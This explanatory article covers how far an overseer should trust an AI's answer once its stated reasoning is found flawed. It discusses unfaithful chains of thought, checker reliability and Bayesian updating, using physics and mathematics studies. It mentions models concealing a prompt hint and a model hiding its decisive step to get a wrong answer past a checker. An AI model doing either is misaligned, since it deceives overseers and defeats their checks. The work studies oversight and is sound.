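# How to update on an AI's conclusion when its stated reasoning turns out to be flawed

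## What can be wrong with an AI's reasoning, and what can an overseer do about it?

Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots and coding agents, usually give reasons along with their answers. People can check an answer by reading the reasons, and they sometimes find a fault, such as an arithmetic error, a step that does not follow, or a source that nobody can find. A person or institution, here called the overseer, must then decide whether to keep relying on the answer. School arithmetic has a clear example of this problem, which is older than computers.

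A pupil who simplifies 16/64 by striking out both 6s gets 1/4, which is correct, but no rule of arithmetic allows that step. In a foreword to Ekhad's *Automated Generation of Anomalous Cancellations* (2017), Doron Zeilberger retells how the writer Haim Shapira once did this in front of a probability class for engineers, and no student commented for more than a minute and a half. Weisstein's *Anomalous Cancellation* lists the only four proper fractions with two-digit numerators and denominators for which the method works: 16/64, 19/95, 26/65 and 49/98. There are 360 such fractions without zeros in which the numerator's last digit matches the denominator's first, so the method fails on the other 356. For example, it turns 17/74, which is about 0.23, into 1/4.

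An engineer who objected "you can't cancel digits, so 16/64 isn't 1/4" would be making a mistake of her own. Logicians call it the argument from fallacy, or the fallacy fallacy. It runs: if this argument were sound, its conclusion would be true; the argument is not sound; so the conclusion is false. One might as well reason that if Rex is a spaniel then Rex is a dog, that Rex is not a spaniel, and that Rex is therefore not a dog. (A bad objection, equally, does not prove that the answer it attacks is right.)

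Still, if a student's only reason for believing that 16/64 equals 1/4 was the cancelled sixes, the objection leaves her with no reason to believe it, even though it is correct. She can get one by dividing top and bottom by 16. Until she does, she may have grounds to doubt the answer, because her method fails 356 times in 360. That doubt rests on the method's record, since the logical error alone shows only that her argument hasn't proved the answer.

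### Chains of thought, summaries and later explanations

A language model writes text in tokens, each a word or part of a word, and every token it writes becomes part of the input for the next. A chain of thought is the step-by-step text a model writes before its final answer. Some models write one because the user asks for it, others because their training rewarded it. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, by Barez, Wu and colleagues, gives the example of a model asked for the perimeter of a right triangle with legs of 5 cm and 12 cm. The model writes that it needs the third side, calculates 25 + 144 = 169, takes the square root to get 13, and adds the sides to get 30 cm. A trace is one complete chain of thought together with its final answer.

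The written steps can help a model reach its answer. A model can do only a fixed depth of computation for each token. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026) explains that writing down partial results lets later steps build on earlier ones. Once the model has written 169, it can use that number. A checker, meaning a human or another model that examines a trace for errors, can read the same text. But the model doesn't have to use the 169. It may have seen this triangle many times in training and have had the 30 available from the start.

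Many overseers never see the chain of thought. According to Anthropic's *Thinking*, a documentation page for developers who use its Claude models, a different model writes a summary of the reasoning, and no setting returns the raw text. On the newest Claude models, even the summary appears only on request. OpenAI also withholds its models' raw reasoning and offers an optional summary. An error in a summary may therefore not be in the original reasoning, because the summarising model may have left out a step or added a false statement.

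An explanation written after the answer is even further removed from the process that produced it. If a user asks how the model got 30, the model writes new text, which cannot have helped produce an answer that already existed. That text may correctly describe what happened, or it may be a plausible reconstruction. Here, "stated reasoning" means any grounds the model gives for its answer, whether in the chain of thought or in a later explanation. A summary is a secondhand account of those grounds.

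### Errors and unfaithfulness

Stated reasoning can go wrong in two ways. One is a reasoning error, meaning a false claim or an invalid step. In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) give a good working definition, strict enough for physicists to apply to numbered solutions. A step is an error if it asserts something untrue about the question, the physics or mathematics needed to answer it, or the contents of earlier steps. Trying an approach and dropping it is not an error, but a false statement made along the way is. Leaving out a proof is not an error unless the unproved claim is false. They mark the first false step rather than the step most responsible for the answer, which is harder to judge. Models do sometimes reach a correct answer without a valid argument, and they list three ways this can happen: the model has memorised the item, it makes a lucky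 guess, or an error cancels out.

Stated reasoning can also be unfaithful, meaning that it does not reflect what produced the answer. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) calls one form of this "post-hoc reasoning", in which the model has settled on its answer before the chain of thought begins. Unfaithful reasoning can include steps that had no effect on the answer. Barez and colleagues propose testing for these by replacing an assertion with its opposite. If the answer stays the same, the assertion was irrelevant. Reasoning can also be unfaithful because it omits something that affected the answer. In their triangle example, suppose the user's prompt contains the false hint that 5 + 12 + 13 = 32. A model might copy the 32 into its last step without mentioning the hint.

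Reasoning can have either fault without the other, as Nwadike and colleagues stress by treating its validity and its faithfulness as separate things to measure. In the invented examples below, a user asks for the price of three tickets at 14 euros each plus a single booking fee of 6 euros. The correct total is 48 euros.

| | Faithful: the steps produced the answer | Unfaithful: something else produced the answer |
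|---|---|---|
| **No error in the steps** | The model works out 3 × 14 = 42 and 42 + 6 = 48, and answers 48 on that basis. | The model takes 48 from a note in the prompt, then writes the same correct sums and never mentions the note. |
| **An error in the steps** | The model writes 3 × 14 = 44, adds 6, and answers 50 because of the slip. | The model takes 48 from the note, then writes 3 × 14 = 44 and 44 + 6 = 48. |

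The one wrong answer in the table comes from a faithful trace. *RFEval* (2026), a faithfulness benchmark, calls this "faithfully wrong", and the instructions for judges in *FaithCoT-Bench* (2025) count a flawed chain as faithful if it truthfully represents the flawed reasoning. But Barez and colleagues reserve "faithful" for reasoning that is both correct and true to the model's decision process, so an arithmetic error alone would disqualify it. The narrower sense, in which faithfulness concerns only what produced the answer, is more useful to an overseer, because incorrect reasoning and unfaithful reasoning need to be investigated differently.

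An overseer can find the mistaken 44 by checking the multiplication. It is harder to tell whether the model used the note, because the two error-free traces are identical. The overseer needs evidence from outside the text, such as what the model answers when someone removes the note. In the trace that goes from 44 + 6 to 48, the written steps lead to 50, so something else probably supplied the 48. An error followed by a right answer is therefore a reason to suspect unfaithfulness as well, although two errors that happen to cancel would look much the same.

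How much unfaithfulness matters depends on what the stated reasoning was supposed to do. The correct ticket sums prove that the price is 48, even if the model got the number some other way, but few answers come with a proof. If a model recommends one job applicant over another and cites her experience, an overseer who learns that the model actually chose her for her surname has lost the main reason for following the recommendation, even if every statement about her experience is true. Users also don't always want faithful reasoning. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* describes a model that receives reasoning with a mistake already in it. If the model disregards the mistake and gives the answer it has reason to think correct, its reasoning is unfaithful, but the user is better served.

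A model's reasoning may rest on evidence that does not exist. The model may cite a clinical trial that nobody ran, quote a statute that no parliament passed, or report the output of a program that it never executed. Each is a false claim about the world and so a reasoning error under the definition above. The logic around it may be flawless, so a checker who tests only whether each step follows from the one before will miss it. Finding it requires looking in the journal or the statute book. The discovery doesn't settle whether the conclusion is true, since a drug may work even if the cited trial does not exist.

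### Undercutting and rebutting

Philosophers call a discovery of this sort a defeater, meaning a consideration that removes or weakens a belief's justification. John Pollock divided defeaters into two types, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Defeaters in Epistemology* gives a standard example of each. In the first, Mary sees what looks like a sheep in a field, but the field's owner tells her there are no sheep in it. His statement is a rebutting defeater because it is evidence that her belief is false. In the second, a visitor to a factory sees widgets that look red, but the superintendent tells him that red lamps are shining on them. This is an undercutting defeater because the visitor has lost his reason to think the widgets are red but has no new reason to think they are another colour. Red widgets would also look red under those lamps. The philosopher Matthew McGrath explains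 that a rebutter counts against the proposition itself, while an undercutter counts against the connection between the proposition and its ground.

Learning that digits do not cancel undercuts the belief that 17/74 is 1/4. Doing the division and getting 0.23 rebuts it.

Discovering that a cited source doesn't exist fits Pollock's two categories less neatly. The discovery shows that a premise was false, but it neither provides evidence against the conclusion nor breaks the link from premise to conclusion. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy puts such cases in a separate category. Its example is a man who believes his computer has a hardware fault because an expert said so, then learns that the diagnosis came from someone who knows little about computers. For an overseer, the effect is the same as with the red lamps, because the conclusion has lost its support but remains an open question.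 It is therefore simplest to count this case as "undercutting" too.

Some errors both undercut a conclusion and provide a way to rebut it. In the trace that reached 50 by way of 3 × 14 = 44, finding the error undercuts 50. Replacing 44 with 42 and keeping the rest of the argument gives 48, which rebuts 50. A nonexistent trial can't be corrected this way, because there is no true result to put in its place. For any error, it therefore helps to ask whether the correct version of the step is known and where the remaining steps then lead.

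Defeat also comes in degrees, and a belief with several supports may be only slightly weaker after losing one. Defeat can also be reversed, for example if the superintendent turns out to have been joking about the lamps. Human and machine checkers sometimes report errors where there are none, and an overseer who finds that the disputed step was correct should restore the answer's earlier support.

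### Distrust, keep or re-derive

An overseer who accepts that the stated reasoning is at fault can distrust the answer, keep it, or have it worked out again.

Distrusting the answer means lowering one's credence in it (one's degree of confidence, from 0 to 1) far enough to stop relying on it. An overseer who does this must think either that the answer had little support apart from the faulty argument or that faults of this kind tend to accompany wrong answers. If many answers are possible, she doesn't have to accept a different one. She can give up 50 as the price of the tickets without settling on another figure. On a yes-or-no question, however, doubting one answer enough means favoring the other. If a model classifies a mole as benign and the doctor's credence in that classification drops below 0.5, the doctor now thinks the mole is more likely malignant than benign. A flaw in the model's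 argument may not be enough reason to think so.

An overseer who keeps the answer despite the flaw should be able to name some other support for it. This might be a second argument in the same trace, the model's record on similar questions, or her own knowledge of the subject. It's also possible that changing the faulty step would not have changed the answer. For example, a trace might give the wrong century for Pythagoras but still compute the hypotenuse correctly and get the right perimeter, 30 cm, because the date plays no part in the calculation. If the faulty argument was what made the answer convincing, the overseer can't count her earlier confidence as support.

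Re-derivation means working the answer out again without relying on the flawed argument, as the student does when she divides 16 and 64 by 16. It takes work, and the overseer has to leave the question open until the work is done and then accept the result, even if it is the old answer. The second attempt also has to be independent of the first in the respect that matters, since someone who starts from the old working can easily repeat its mistake. The overseer may be unable to re-derive the answer, because people often ask an AI system questions they cannot answer themselves. The new working then has to come from another expert, another model or a fresh run of the same model.

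How confident an overseer should be in an answer depends on the evidence, but whether to act on it also depends on how much harm a mistake would do, whether the overseer could reverse it, and how much harm waiting would do. An engineer who is 95 per cent confident that a load calculation is right should not open the bridge on that basis. A doctor who thinks a bacterial infection is only 40 per cent likely may start antibiotics tonight if the infection would be dangerous and the drug is mild. The same flaw in the same trace can therefore justify a halt in one setting and hardly matter in another, even when the two overseers are equally confident in the answer.

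Accepting the argument for use elsewhere requires the most of it. Someone who wants only the value of 16/64 can take 1/4, but anyone who wants to teach the method, build it into a spreadsheet, or let a model apply it to the next thousand fractions needs it to work on fractions such as 17/74, where it fails. The web page for *Automated Generation of Anomalous Cancellations* recommends the cancelled sixes as a reply to students who complain of getting zero credit for a right answer that they reached by a wrong method. The teacher accepts the answer but gives no credit for the method because the student will use it again.

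## How often is the answer right when the reasoning contains an error?

On a set of hard physics questions, 22 per cent of the AI reasoning traces that contained an error still ended in the right answer. Yeadon and colleagues marked 237 traces from three models step by step and found an error in 107, of which 24 reached the right answer. All 130 traces without an error were right, and the models were right 65 per cent of the time overall. An error therefore made a wrong answer much more likely, but far from certain.

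### Marking the physics traces

The questions came from Humanity's Last Exam, a public collection of 2,500 very hard questions. Yeadon and colleagues kept physics questions that take several steps and have one exact answer, and they excluded multiple choice because a model can guess. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each wrote one numbered solution to each of 79 questions. Nobody planted errors in the solutions. The team also closely examined 99 questions and found that the official answers to 16 were incorrect or made no physical sense, so they marked the solutions against corrected answers.

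Finding the errors was harder than marking the answers. Physicists read 174 of the 237 traces, and separately, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 debated all 237 over five rounds. The lead author then combined the two sets of labels and settled disagreements without seeing which side had proposed which label. In the traces that both had covered, the physicists and the models agreed on whether the answer was right 95.6 per cent of the time, and on whether the reasoning contained an error 79.3 per cent of the time. When both named a faulty step, they picked the same one only 51.4 per cent of the time, compared with 15.1 per cent expected by chance. In a pilot with six human experts, pairs agreed on the exact step 43 per cent of the time.

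The 22 per cent figure is uncertain because the lead author decided the label for 16 of the 24 traces that combined a right answer with an error. Labelling six of the 24 as error-free would lower the rate to 18 per cent, and finding errors in six more traces with right answers would raise it to 27 per cent. The labellers could plausibly have missed such errors, because they knew the right answers and may have read more leniently when a trace reached one.

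### Errors that left the answer right

Yeadon and colleagues also sorted the 24 errors by their role in the reasoning. Eight were in an approach that the model abandoned or a claim that it later repaired. In one trace, the model wrote that a matrix had rank one, but several steps later it calculated the true rank and reached the correct result. Seven were in side claims that were not part of the requested answer. In one of these, the model misdescribed the phase of a wave passing through a slab of material, but the task was to find only the wave's amplitude.

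Another seven were numerical or algebraic slips that did not change the answer. In one, the model put the wrong factor into both halves of a product. The factor could only be 1 or −1, so its square was 1 either way and the mistake cancelled out.

In the remaining two traces, the argument for the answer did fail. One question used a mathematical model of a violin and asked, among other things, whether clipping a mute onto the bridge raises or lowers a particular resonance frequency. The AI model answered that the frequency goes down because the amplitude goes down, but amplitude is a different quantity. The frequency actually goes down because the mute adds mass. With only two possible answers, an irrelevant argument had a fair chance of leading to the right one.

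The rate depends heavily on these roles. A trace with a wrong answer must contain an error that affected the answer, so a failure spoiled the answer in 83 traces, while in only two did the supporting argument fail and the answer turn out right anyway. Two cases are too few to support a percentage, and Yeadon and colleagues offer them only as illustrations. Still, most of the right answers in the 22 per cent come from traces whose errors didn't harm the answer. An overseer who knows only that a trace contains an error doesn't know which role that error played.

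### A higher rate in longer traces

Wang, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Jury*, got a very different figure, 58 per cent. They ran Nemotron 3 Super, an open-weight model, 64 times on each of the 30 problems in AIME 2026, an American school mathematics competition with whole-number answers. A "jury" of four other models then read each of the 1,920 traces and reported defects by step and severity. The jury found something wrong in 877 traces, and 505 of those had the right answer. Of the 1,043 traces in which it found nothing wrong, 1,031 had the right answer.

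The two rates differ for several reasons. Overall accuracy was 80 per cent for Nemotron and 65 per cent on the physics questions. Nemotron's traces were also longer, at around 150 steps each, while a typical physics trace had ten or twelve. Longer traces have more room for dead ends and slips that the model later corrects. No human checked the jury's findings, so some of the 505 right answers may have had no errors in their reasoning.

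The severity of the defects was more informative than their presence. Traces with right answers had 0.17 "fatal" defects on average, and traces with wrong answers had 2.31, about fourteen times as many. Under the jury's instructions, a defect is fatal only if it would teach a reader a false general rule or fact, such as a wrong formula. An arithmetic mistake in one step is only "major", even if it ruins the answer. A trace can therefore contain a fatal defect and still reach the right answer. Because right answers were four times as common as wrong ones, more than a fifth of all the fatal defects were in traces with right answers.

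Some studies report how often right answers come with flawed reasoning, which is easy to confuse with how often flawed reasoning leads to right answers. Ye, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Correctness*, used Claude to judge answers from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small mathematics model, and found flawed reasoning behind 26 per cent of the right ones. In one example from their training data, the task is to find a counterfeit among four coins of 1, 2, 3 and 5 grams. The trace begins by weighing the two lightest coins against the two heaviest, which would not balance even if every coin were genuine, but still arrives at the correct minimum of two weighings. The share of right answers with flawed reasoning is 16 per cent for the physics traces and 33 per cent for Nemotron. An overseer who has found a flaw cannot work out from these percentages alone how likely the answer is to be right, because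 she also needs to know how many flawed traces end in wrong answers.

### How reliable is a report of an error?

Most overseers don't have a team of physicists to read the trace and will rely on another model, which may report an error that doesn't exist. Yeadon and colleagues had eight models check their traces without giving the models the right answers. In the table, sensitivity is the share of flawed traces that the checker flagged, and specificity is the share of clean traces that it let pass. The last column is calculated from those two figures and the numbers of flawed and clean traces.

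| Checker | Sensitivity | Specificity | Flags that were correct (approx.) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 97% | 8% | 46% |
| Qwen3-32B | 68% | 38% | 47% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 34% | 74% | 52% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 65% | 54% | 54% |
| Grok 4.3 | 43% | 84% | 68% |
| Kimi K3 | 39% | 90% | 76% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 77% | 82% | 78% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 73% | 96% | 94% |

DeepSeek V4 Flash flagged almost every trace, so it caught almost all the flawed ones. Its flags were therefore correct about as often as flags on randomly chosen traces, 45 per cent of which contained an error. Fable 5's flags were nearly always correct, but it missed more than a quarter of the flawed traces. Even correct flags often pointed to the wrong step. On average, the eight checkers flagged a flawed trace and named its first faulty step only 26 per cent of the time.

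Because of false alarms, an answer is more likely to be right when a checker reports an error than when the error has been confirmed. A checker with the panel's average rates would flag about 66 of the 107 flawed traces and 45 of the 130 clean ones. All 45 of those clean traces have right answers, and so would about 12 of the flagged flawed ones, because the panel caught roughly half of the 24 errors that left the answer right. The answer would therefore be right in about 57 of the 111 flagged traces, or roughly half, compared with 22 per cent of the traces in which the labellers confirmed an error. Before giving up an answer, an overseer should confirm that the alleged error is real.

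Other tests found false alarms. In *C2-Faith*, Mittal and Arike (2026) took 450 mathematical solutions in which human annotators had approved every step, and replaced one step in each with a plausible but illogical one. Three older models (GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-V3.1 and o4-mini) reported errors in 88 to 94 per cent of the altered solutions, but also in 40 to 55 per cent of the originals.

It helps to read the checker's objections. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) tested whether models notice that an answer cites an outdated technical standard. When the answer cited the current document, Claude raised some objection in 19 of 48 cases and Gemini in 22, but none of those objections was that the document was outdated. An overseer who only counted flags would have doubted about two in five of these answers, but could have dismissed the objections as irrelevant after reading them.

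People also see errors where there are none. In *An Enigma of Artificial Reason*, Sun, Yeo and colleagues (2026) asked 195 American adults to grade solutions to school-level word problems, and the participants marked down about 17 per cent of the flawless ones.

Checkers also do worse as the problems get harder. For *Hard2Verify* (2025), Pandit, Xu and colleagues had mathematicians spend more than 500 hours labelling 1,860 steps in AI-written solutions to olympiad problems. The researchers scored checkers from 0 to 100 with a measure that combines the share of good cases passed with the share of bad ones caught, so a checker that approves everything gets zero. One specialised checker had scored 78.3 at finding the first error on ProcessBench, a 2024 test with easier problems, but scored 37.3 at the same task on Hard2Verify, where GPT-5 scored 69.7. The weaker checkers failed mostly by marking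 nearly every step as correct, so their approval was weak evidence that a step was right.

Pooling several readings of a solution helps to find its errors. On the Hard2Verify solutions, Wang and colleagues had three copies of an open-weight model, gpt-oss-120b, read each solution separately and then discuss their findings. Together they scored 82.3 at judging individual steps, 13 points more than the best of the three alone. The gain came mainly from errors that one copy caught and another missed. Requiring a majority to name the same step removed most of that gain, because the copies seldom chose the same one.

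### Checking the answer instead of the argument

A checker can often tell that a trace contains an error just from seeing that the answer is wrong. To measure how much their checkers relied on this, Yeadon and colleagues repeated the test after giving them the correct answer, certified as correct, and warning them that bad reasoning can lead to a right answer. The checkers now flagged 30 percentage points more of the traces with wrong answers, but did no better, and possibly slightly worse, on the 24 traces with an error and a right answer. A program that only compared final answers with the certified one would have beaten every checker in the table on the average of sensitivity and specificity.

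The team then gave seven of the eight checkers false certificates, which presented the wrong answers from 82 traces as the known correct ones. The reasoning was unchanged, but the share of traces flagged fell 66 percentage points below its level with the true certificate and 39 points below its level with no certificate. In 177 cases, a checker had previously named the exact faulty step without help. The checkers passed 2 of those cases as error-free with the true certificate and 98 with the false one.

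A false certificate could also lead checkers to report errors in sound reasoning. For 50 clean traces, the team certified a wrong answer that another model had given to the same question. Flagging rose by 0.580. In 165 of the 199 new flags, the checker blamed a particular step in the reasoning, rather than just noting that the answers didn't match, although the labellers had found nothing wrong. The strongest checkers were no less susceptible to false certificates. Fable 5 flagged 83 per cent of wrong-answer traces without a certificate, but only 19 per cent when a false certificate confirmed the wrong answer.

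It can be reasonable to trust a certificate, since a reliable answer key is good evidence about whether a trace went wrong. But an overseer may count the same evidence twice. If she tells the checker which answer she expects, and it then reports an error in a trace that disagrees, the report may reflect little more than her own expectation. She learns more by asking for the check before she reveals the answer she expects.

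A capable checker can work out the answer without the answer key, so withholding the key doesn't remove the problem. The jurors saw each final answer and could look harder for faults when they thought it was wrong, which may have widened the gap in their defect counts.

Taşaltı, Hüdaverdi and Semedo (2026), in *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?*, tested the kind of judge that CoT-Pass@k relies on. This published measure of mathematical ability gives a model credit for a right answer only if a language-model judge also approves the reasoning. They took 720 correct solutions, made four damaged versions of each, and recorded how often three judges approved them. R1-distill is the judge that the measure's inventors used.

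| Version of the solution | V4-Flash | Qwen3.6 | R1-distill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 93% | 98% | 90% |
| One number in the middle changed, answer right | 93% | 98% | 92% |
| Last quarter of the reasoning deleted, answer right | 85% | 92% | 87% |
| Only the final answer changed, to a wrong one | 18% | 34% | 71% |
| The same wrong answer substituted throughout | 25% | 54% | 62% |

Changing a number in the middle of a solution had no measurable effect on any judge. Changing only the last number made V4-Flash and Qwen3.6 reject most solutions. Both accepted more solutions when the reasoning also used the wrong number, even though those solutions contained more false statements. They seem to have rewarded agreement between the reasoning and the answer. R1-distill accepted most of the wrong answers whether or not the reasoning matched them.

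These judges missed errors that Mittal and Arike's judges usually reported, because the edits were much milder. Mittal and Arike rewrote a whole step so that it no longer followed, in solutions with a median of 13 steps. Taşaltı and colleagues altered a single number in solutions that mostly ran to more than ten thousand tokens, and did not check by hand whether later steps used it. Some of these changes may have mattered no more than a typo. But deleting the last quarter of the argument is a substantial change, and the judges still approved at least 85 per cent of those solutions.

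Sun and colleagues found the same weakness in newer models. They prepared 1,001 mathematical solutions with right answers but damaged reasoning, by removing a step, shuffling the steps, dropping a fact from the question or replacing the argument with a circular one. GPT-5 marked down 52 per cent of them, and Claude Fable 5, the best of nine models, 83 per cent. When the answer was wrong as well, every model caught at least 97 per cent. Experiments on four open-weight models suggest that the right answer was part of the reason models missed the flaws. When the researchers took solutions that a model had wrongly approved and replaced its internal representation of the right answer with that of a wrong one, more than half of the approvals turned into rejections.

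Some of this damage would not count as an error by the physicists' definition, which excludes omissions. Models are especially likely to accept reasoning with gaps. In an example from *LogicGraph* (2026), a trace omitted the rule connecting its premises to its conclusion. A formal proof checker rejected the step, but the language models accepted it, apparently because they supplied the missing rule themselves.

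A model's approval is therefore weak evidence that an argument is sound, particularly if the answer looks right. Because errors that leave the answer right are harder for checkers to catch, the errors that reach an overseer will come from wrong answers more often than errors in general do.

### Where these rates may not carry over

The 22 per cent figure comes from difficult physics questions with exact answers. Right answers should accompany bad reasoning more often on yes-or-no questions, where a worthless argument still has an even chance of reaching the right answer. When the task is to write a proof, the reasoning is the answer, so a proof with a broken step fails even if the theorem is true. Most of the Hard2Verify problems are open-ended in this way. Memorisation could also raise the rate of right answers on public test questions, but would help less on a company's private ones.

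All of these error counts come from mathematics and physics. They don't measure how often a diagnosis is right when the model has misread a scan report, or how often legal advice is right when a step in the argument fails. Such conclusions often draw on several partly independent reasons, so they might still be right when one of those reasons contains an error. They are also harder to mark as right or wrong, and the checkers may be less accurate in these fields. *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* (2026) points out that a model which can't tell whether an answer is correct may not be able to judge the reasoning behind it either.

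These results depend on the models as much as on the subject. Taşaltı and colleagues took their damaged solutions from two small models, with 4 and 9 billion parameters, and their judges did not include any laboratory's flagship model. In a separate comparison, one judge approved the reasoning behind 62 per cent of the right answers from an older generation of models and 95 per cent of those from a newer one. Newer models may reason better when they get the answer right, but approval from a judge that overlooks altered numbers can't establish that.

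The physics traces were also tidy solutions, because the prompt asked for numbered steps. An overseer who reads raw working will see more false starts, so the rate for long traces like Nemotron's may be closer to what she finds. Finally, the errors in the physics traces were ordinary mistakes. A model trying to get a wrong answer past a checker would have reason to hide the step that mattered, so neither the 22 per cent nor the checkers' scores can be expected to hold for such a model.

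## How far should a discovered error lower confidence in the answer?

An overseer who finds an error in a trace needs two numbers to work out how much confidence the answer should lose. One is p, her credence in the answer before she checked the reasoning. The other is e, the share of right answers whose reasoning contains an error. Suppose for now that every wrong answer has an error behind it. Out of 1,000 answers like this one, 1,000p are right, and 1,000pe of those have a flawed trace. The other 1,000(1 − p) are wrong, and all of them have a flawed trace. Her new credence is the share of right answers among all the flawed traces:

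credence after a confirmed error = pe / (pe + 1 − p)

This applies Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability given new evidence. In the physics traces that Yeadon and colleagues marked, 154 of 237 answers were right, so p is 0.65, and 24 of those 154 had an error, so e is 0.156. The formula gives 0.101 / (0.101 + 0.35), or 0.22. This must match the direct count, 24 of 107, because both use the same data. The formula becomes useful when an overseer puts in other values.

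| Credence before (p) | e = 0.05 | e = 0.156 | e = 0.5 | e = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.65 | 0.08 | 0.22 | 0.48 | 0.63 |
| 0.80 | 0.17 | 0.38 | 0.67 | 0.78 |
| 0.95 | 0.49 | 0.75 | 0.90 | 0.94 |

If the overseer's confidence was 0.95 for good reasons, an error of the physics kind lowers it to 0.75. If nearly all good solutions contain slips (e = 0.9), an error lowers her confidence only from 0.65 to 0.63. An error makes the answer more likely wrong than right only when e is below (1 − p)/p, which is 0.54 when p is 0.65 and about 0.05 when p is 0.95.

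The value of 0.9 is an assumption, though long traces make it plausible. In *FoE*, Jiang, Dong and colleagues (2026) grouped the errors in solutions by Qwen3-8B, a small reasoning model, into trees that each grow from one original mistake. The model's first solution to a 2025 AIME competition problem contained 6.9 such trees on average, compared with 1.1 for school word problems. Those averages don't give e, because they cover right and wrong answers together. In *ReasoningFlow*, Lee, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) found that only 14.4 per cent of the erroneous steps in long traces led to a wrong final answer. That figure doesn't give e either, because it is a share of steps rather than of traces, and one long trace can contribute dozens of steps.

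### When wrong answers show no error

Some wrong answers come with reasoning that has no detectable error. If f is the share of wrong answers in which a check finds an error, the formula becomes pe / (pe + (1 − p)f). The new odds that the answer is right are the old odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio, e / f, which is the probability of finding an error if the answer is right divided by the probability of finding one if it is wrong. The further this ratio is below 1, the more the finding counts against the answer.

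In the competition traces in *Reasoning Jury*, Wang and colleagues' jury of models found defects in 505 of 1,536 traces with right answers and 372 of 384 with wrong ones, so e is 0.33, f is 0.97 and the ratio is 0.34. Before checking, the odds that an answer was right were 4 to 1. Finding a defect lowers them to 1.36 to 1, a credence of 0.58.

Here f was close to 1, but it can be much lower. *Detection Is Not Enough* (2026) examined 1,068 failures of a model with an average accuracy of 27.8 per cent. Only 32.9 per cent of the failures contained a false equation that anyone could locate. In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026) studied AI agents on long tasks such as repairing software. About 43 per cent of the failed runs had no single decisive mistake, because the failure built up gradually.

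With p and e at their physics values, lowering f from 1 to 0.57 would raise the final credence from 0.22 to 0.34. In practice e would usually fall too, since a check that misses errors in wrong answers will also miss some in right ones. A low f matters more when the check finds no error. If two thirds of wrong answers would pass, passing is weak evidence that the answer is right.

### Confirmed errors and flags

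A flag should lower credence less than a confirmed error does, because some flags are false alarms. On average, the eight checkers that Yeadon and colleagues tested flagged about 37 per cent of the traces with right answers and about 65 per cent of those with wrong ones. The ratio of these rates is 0.57, so a flag lowers a credence of 0.65 to about 0.52. The last two columns below are calculated from the published rates, and the rates for individual checkers are approximate.

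| Finding | Share of right answers | Share of wrong answers | Likelihood ratio | Credence, starting from 0.65 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labellers confirm an error | 16% | 100% | 0.16 | 0.22 |
| Average checker flags the trace | 37% | 65% | 0.57 | 0.52 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash flags it | 92% | 99% | 0.93 | 0.63 |
| Claude Fable 5 flags it | 9% | 83% | 0.11 | 0.16 |
| Average checker passes it | 63% | 35% | 1.8 | 0.77 |

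Checkers vary widely around the average. A flag from DeepSeek V4 Flash should hardly lower the overseer's confidence in the answer. A flag from Fable 5 should lower it even more than a confirmed error should, because Fable 5 missed most of the errors that left the answer right, so its flags fell mainly on wrong answers.

An overseer can also investigate whether the flagged error is real. With the average checker, her confidence in the answer falls from 0.52 to 0.19 if she confirms the error and rises to nearly 1 if she shows that the objection is mistaken, since every error-free physics trace had a right answer. Outside this set of questions, an error-free trace would be weaker evidence of a right answer, but the two findings would still move her confidence in opposite directions.

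### Back to the track record, or below it

Before reading any reasoning, an overseer can rely on the model's track record, meaning how often it is right on questions of this kind. For the physics questions that was 65 per cent. Finding an error in the argument should return her confidence to this figure only when e equals f, meaning that errors of this kind turn up as often in right answers as in wrong ones. A misspelt name or a wrong date for Pythagoras probably meets that condition, and a flag from a checker that flags nearly everything comes close.

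In Pollock's terms, a reasoning error undercuts the argument. Most reasoning errors are also more common behind wrong answers, so finding one is some evidence against the answer and pushes credence below the record. Suppose the average checker passes a physics trace and the overseer's credence rises to 0.77. She then confirms an error that the checker missed. Among the traces that such a checker passes, about 41 contain an error and about 12 of those have a right answer, so her credence should fall to 0.28, which is well below the record of 0.65.

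The value of p must not include support from the argument that failed. Suppose an overseer's confidence starts at 0.65 and rises to 0.95 when she reads a persuasive trace, and she then finds an error in that trace. She should put 0.65 into the formula, which gives 0.22, because the increase came from the flawed trace. She may use 0.95, which gives 0.75, only if the increase came from somewhere else, such as a measurement or her own knowledge of the subject.

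### A weak case from an able arguer

A bad argument can also count against its conclusion when it comes from a capable advocate who had every reason to make a good case, because perhaps no good case was available. Harris, Corner and Hahn (2013), in *James is polite and punctual (and useless)*, analyse the everyday version, in which faint praise lowers the reader's opinion of a candidate. Although praise should help a candidate or at worst have no effect, they argue that faint praise does harm because of what it leaves out.

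Harris, Corner and Hahn (2009) set out the condition formally in *Damned by Faint Praise*. James has applied to study mathematics, and his maths teacher's reference praises only his punctuality and manners. Let h be the claim that James is good at maths and n the fact that the reference doesn't mention his ability. The omission counts against James if P(n | h) is less than P(n | not-h), that is, if the teacher would be less likely to leave out his ability when he is good at maths than when he isn't. This requires a teacher who knows how good James is, wants to help him and won't lie. A tutor who meets James once a term might leave it out either way. And if the teacher has already praised his mathematics, adding that he is punctual doesn't count against him.

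They tested this on 95 students at Cardiff University, who rated from 0 to 100 whether a university should accept James. A weak reference from the maths teacher lowered the ratings. The same words had no reliable effect when they came from the tutor, and they raised the ratings slightly when they followed a strong paragraph from the teacher. The students also estimated the two probabilities. Of the 62 who saw only the weak reference and gave estimates, 58 satisfied the inequality, and none of the other four marked James down. About half of the 62 had read the tutor's reference, so many of those students also satisfied the inequality, even though that reference didn't reliably lower ratings. A small difference between the probabilities may not be enough to change anyone's mind.

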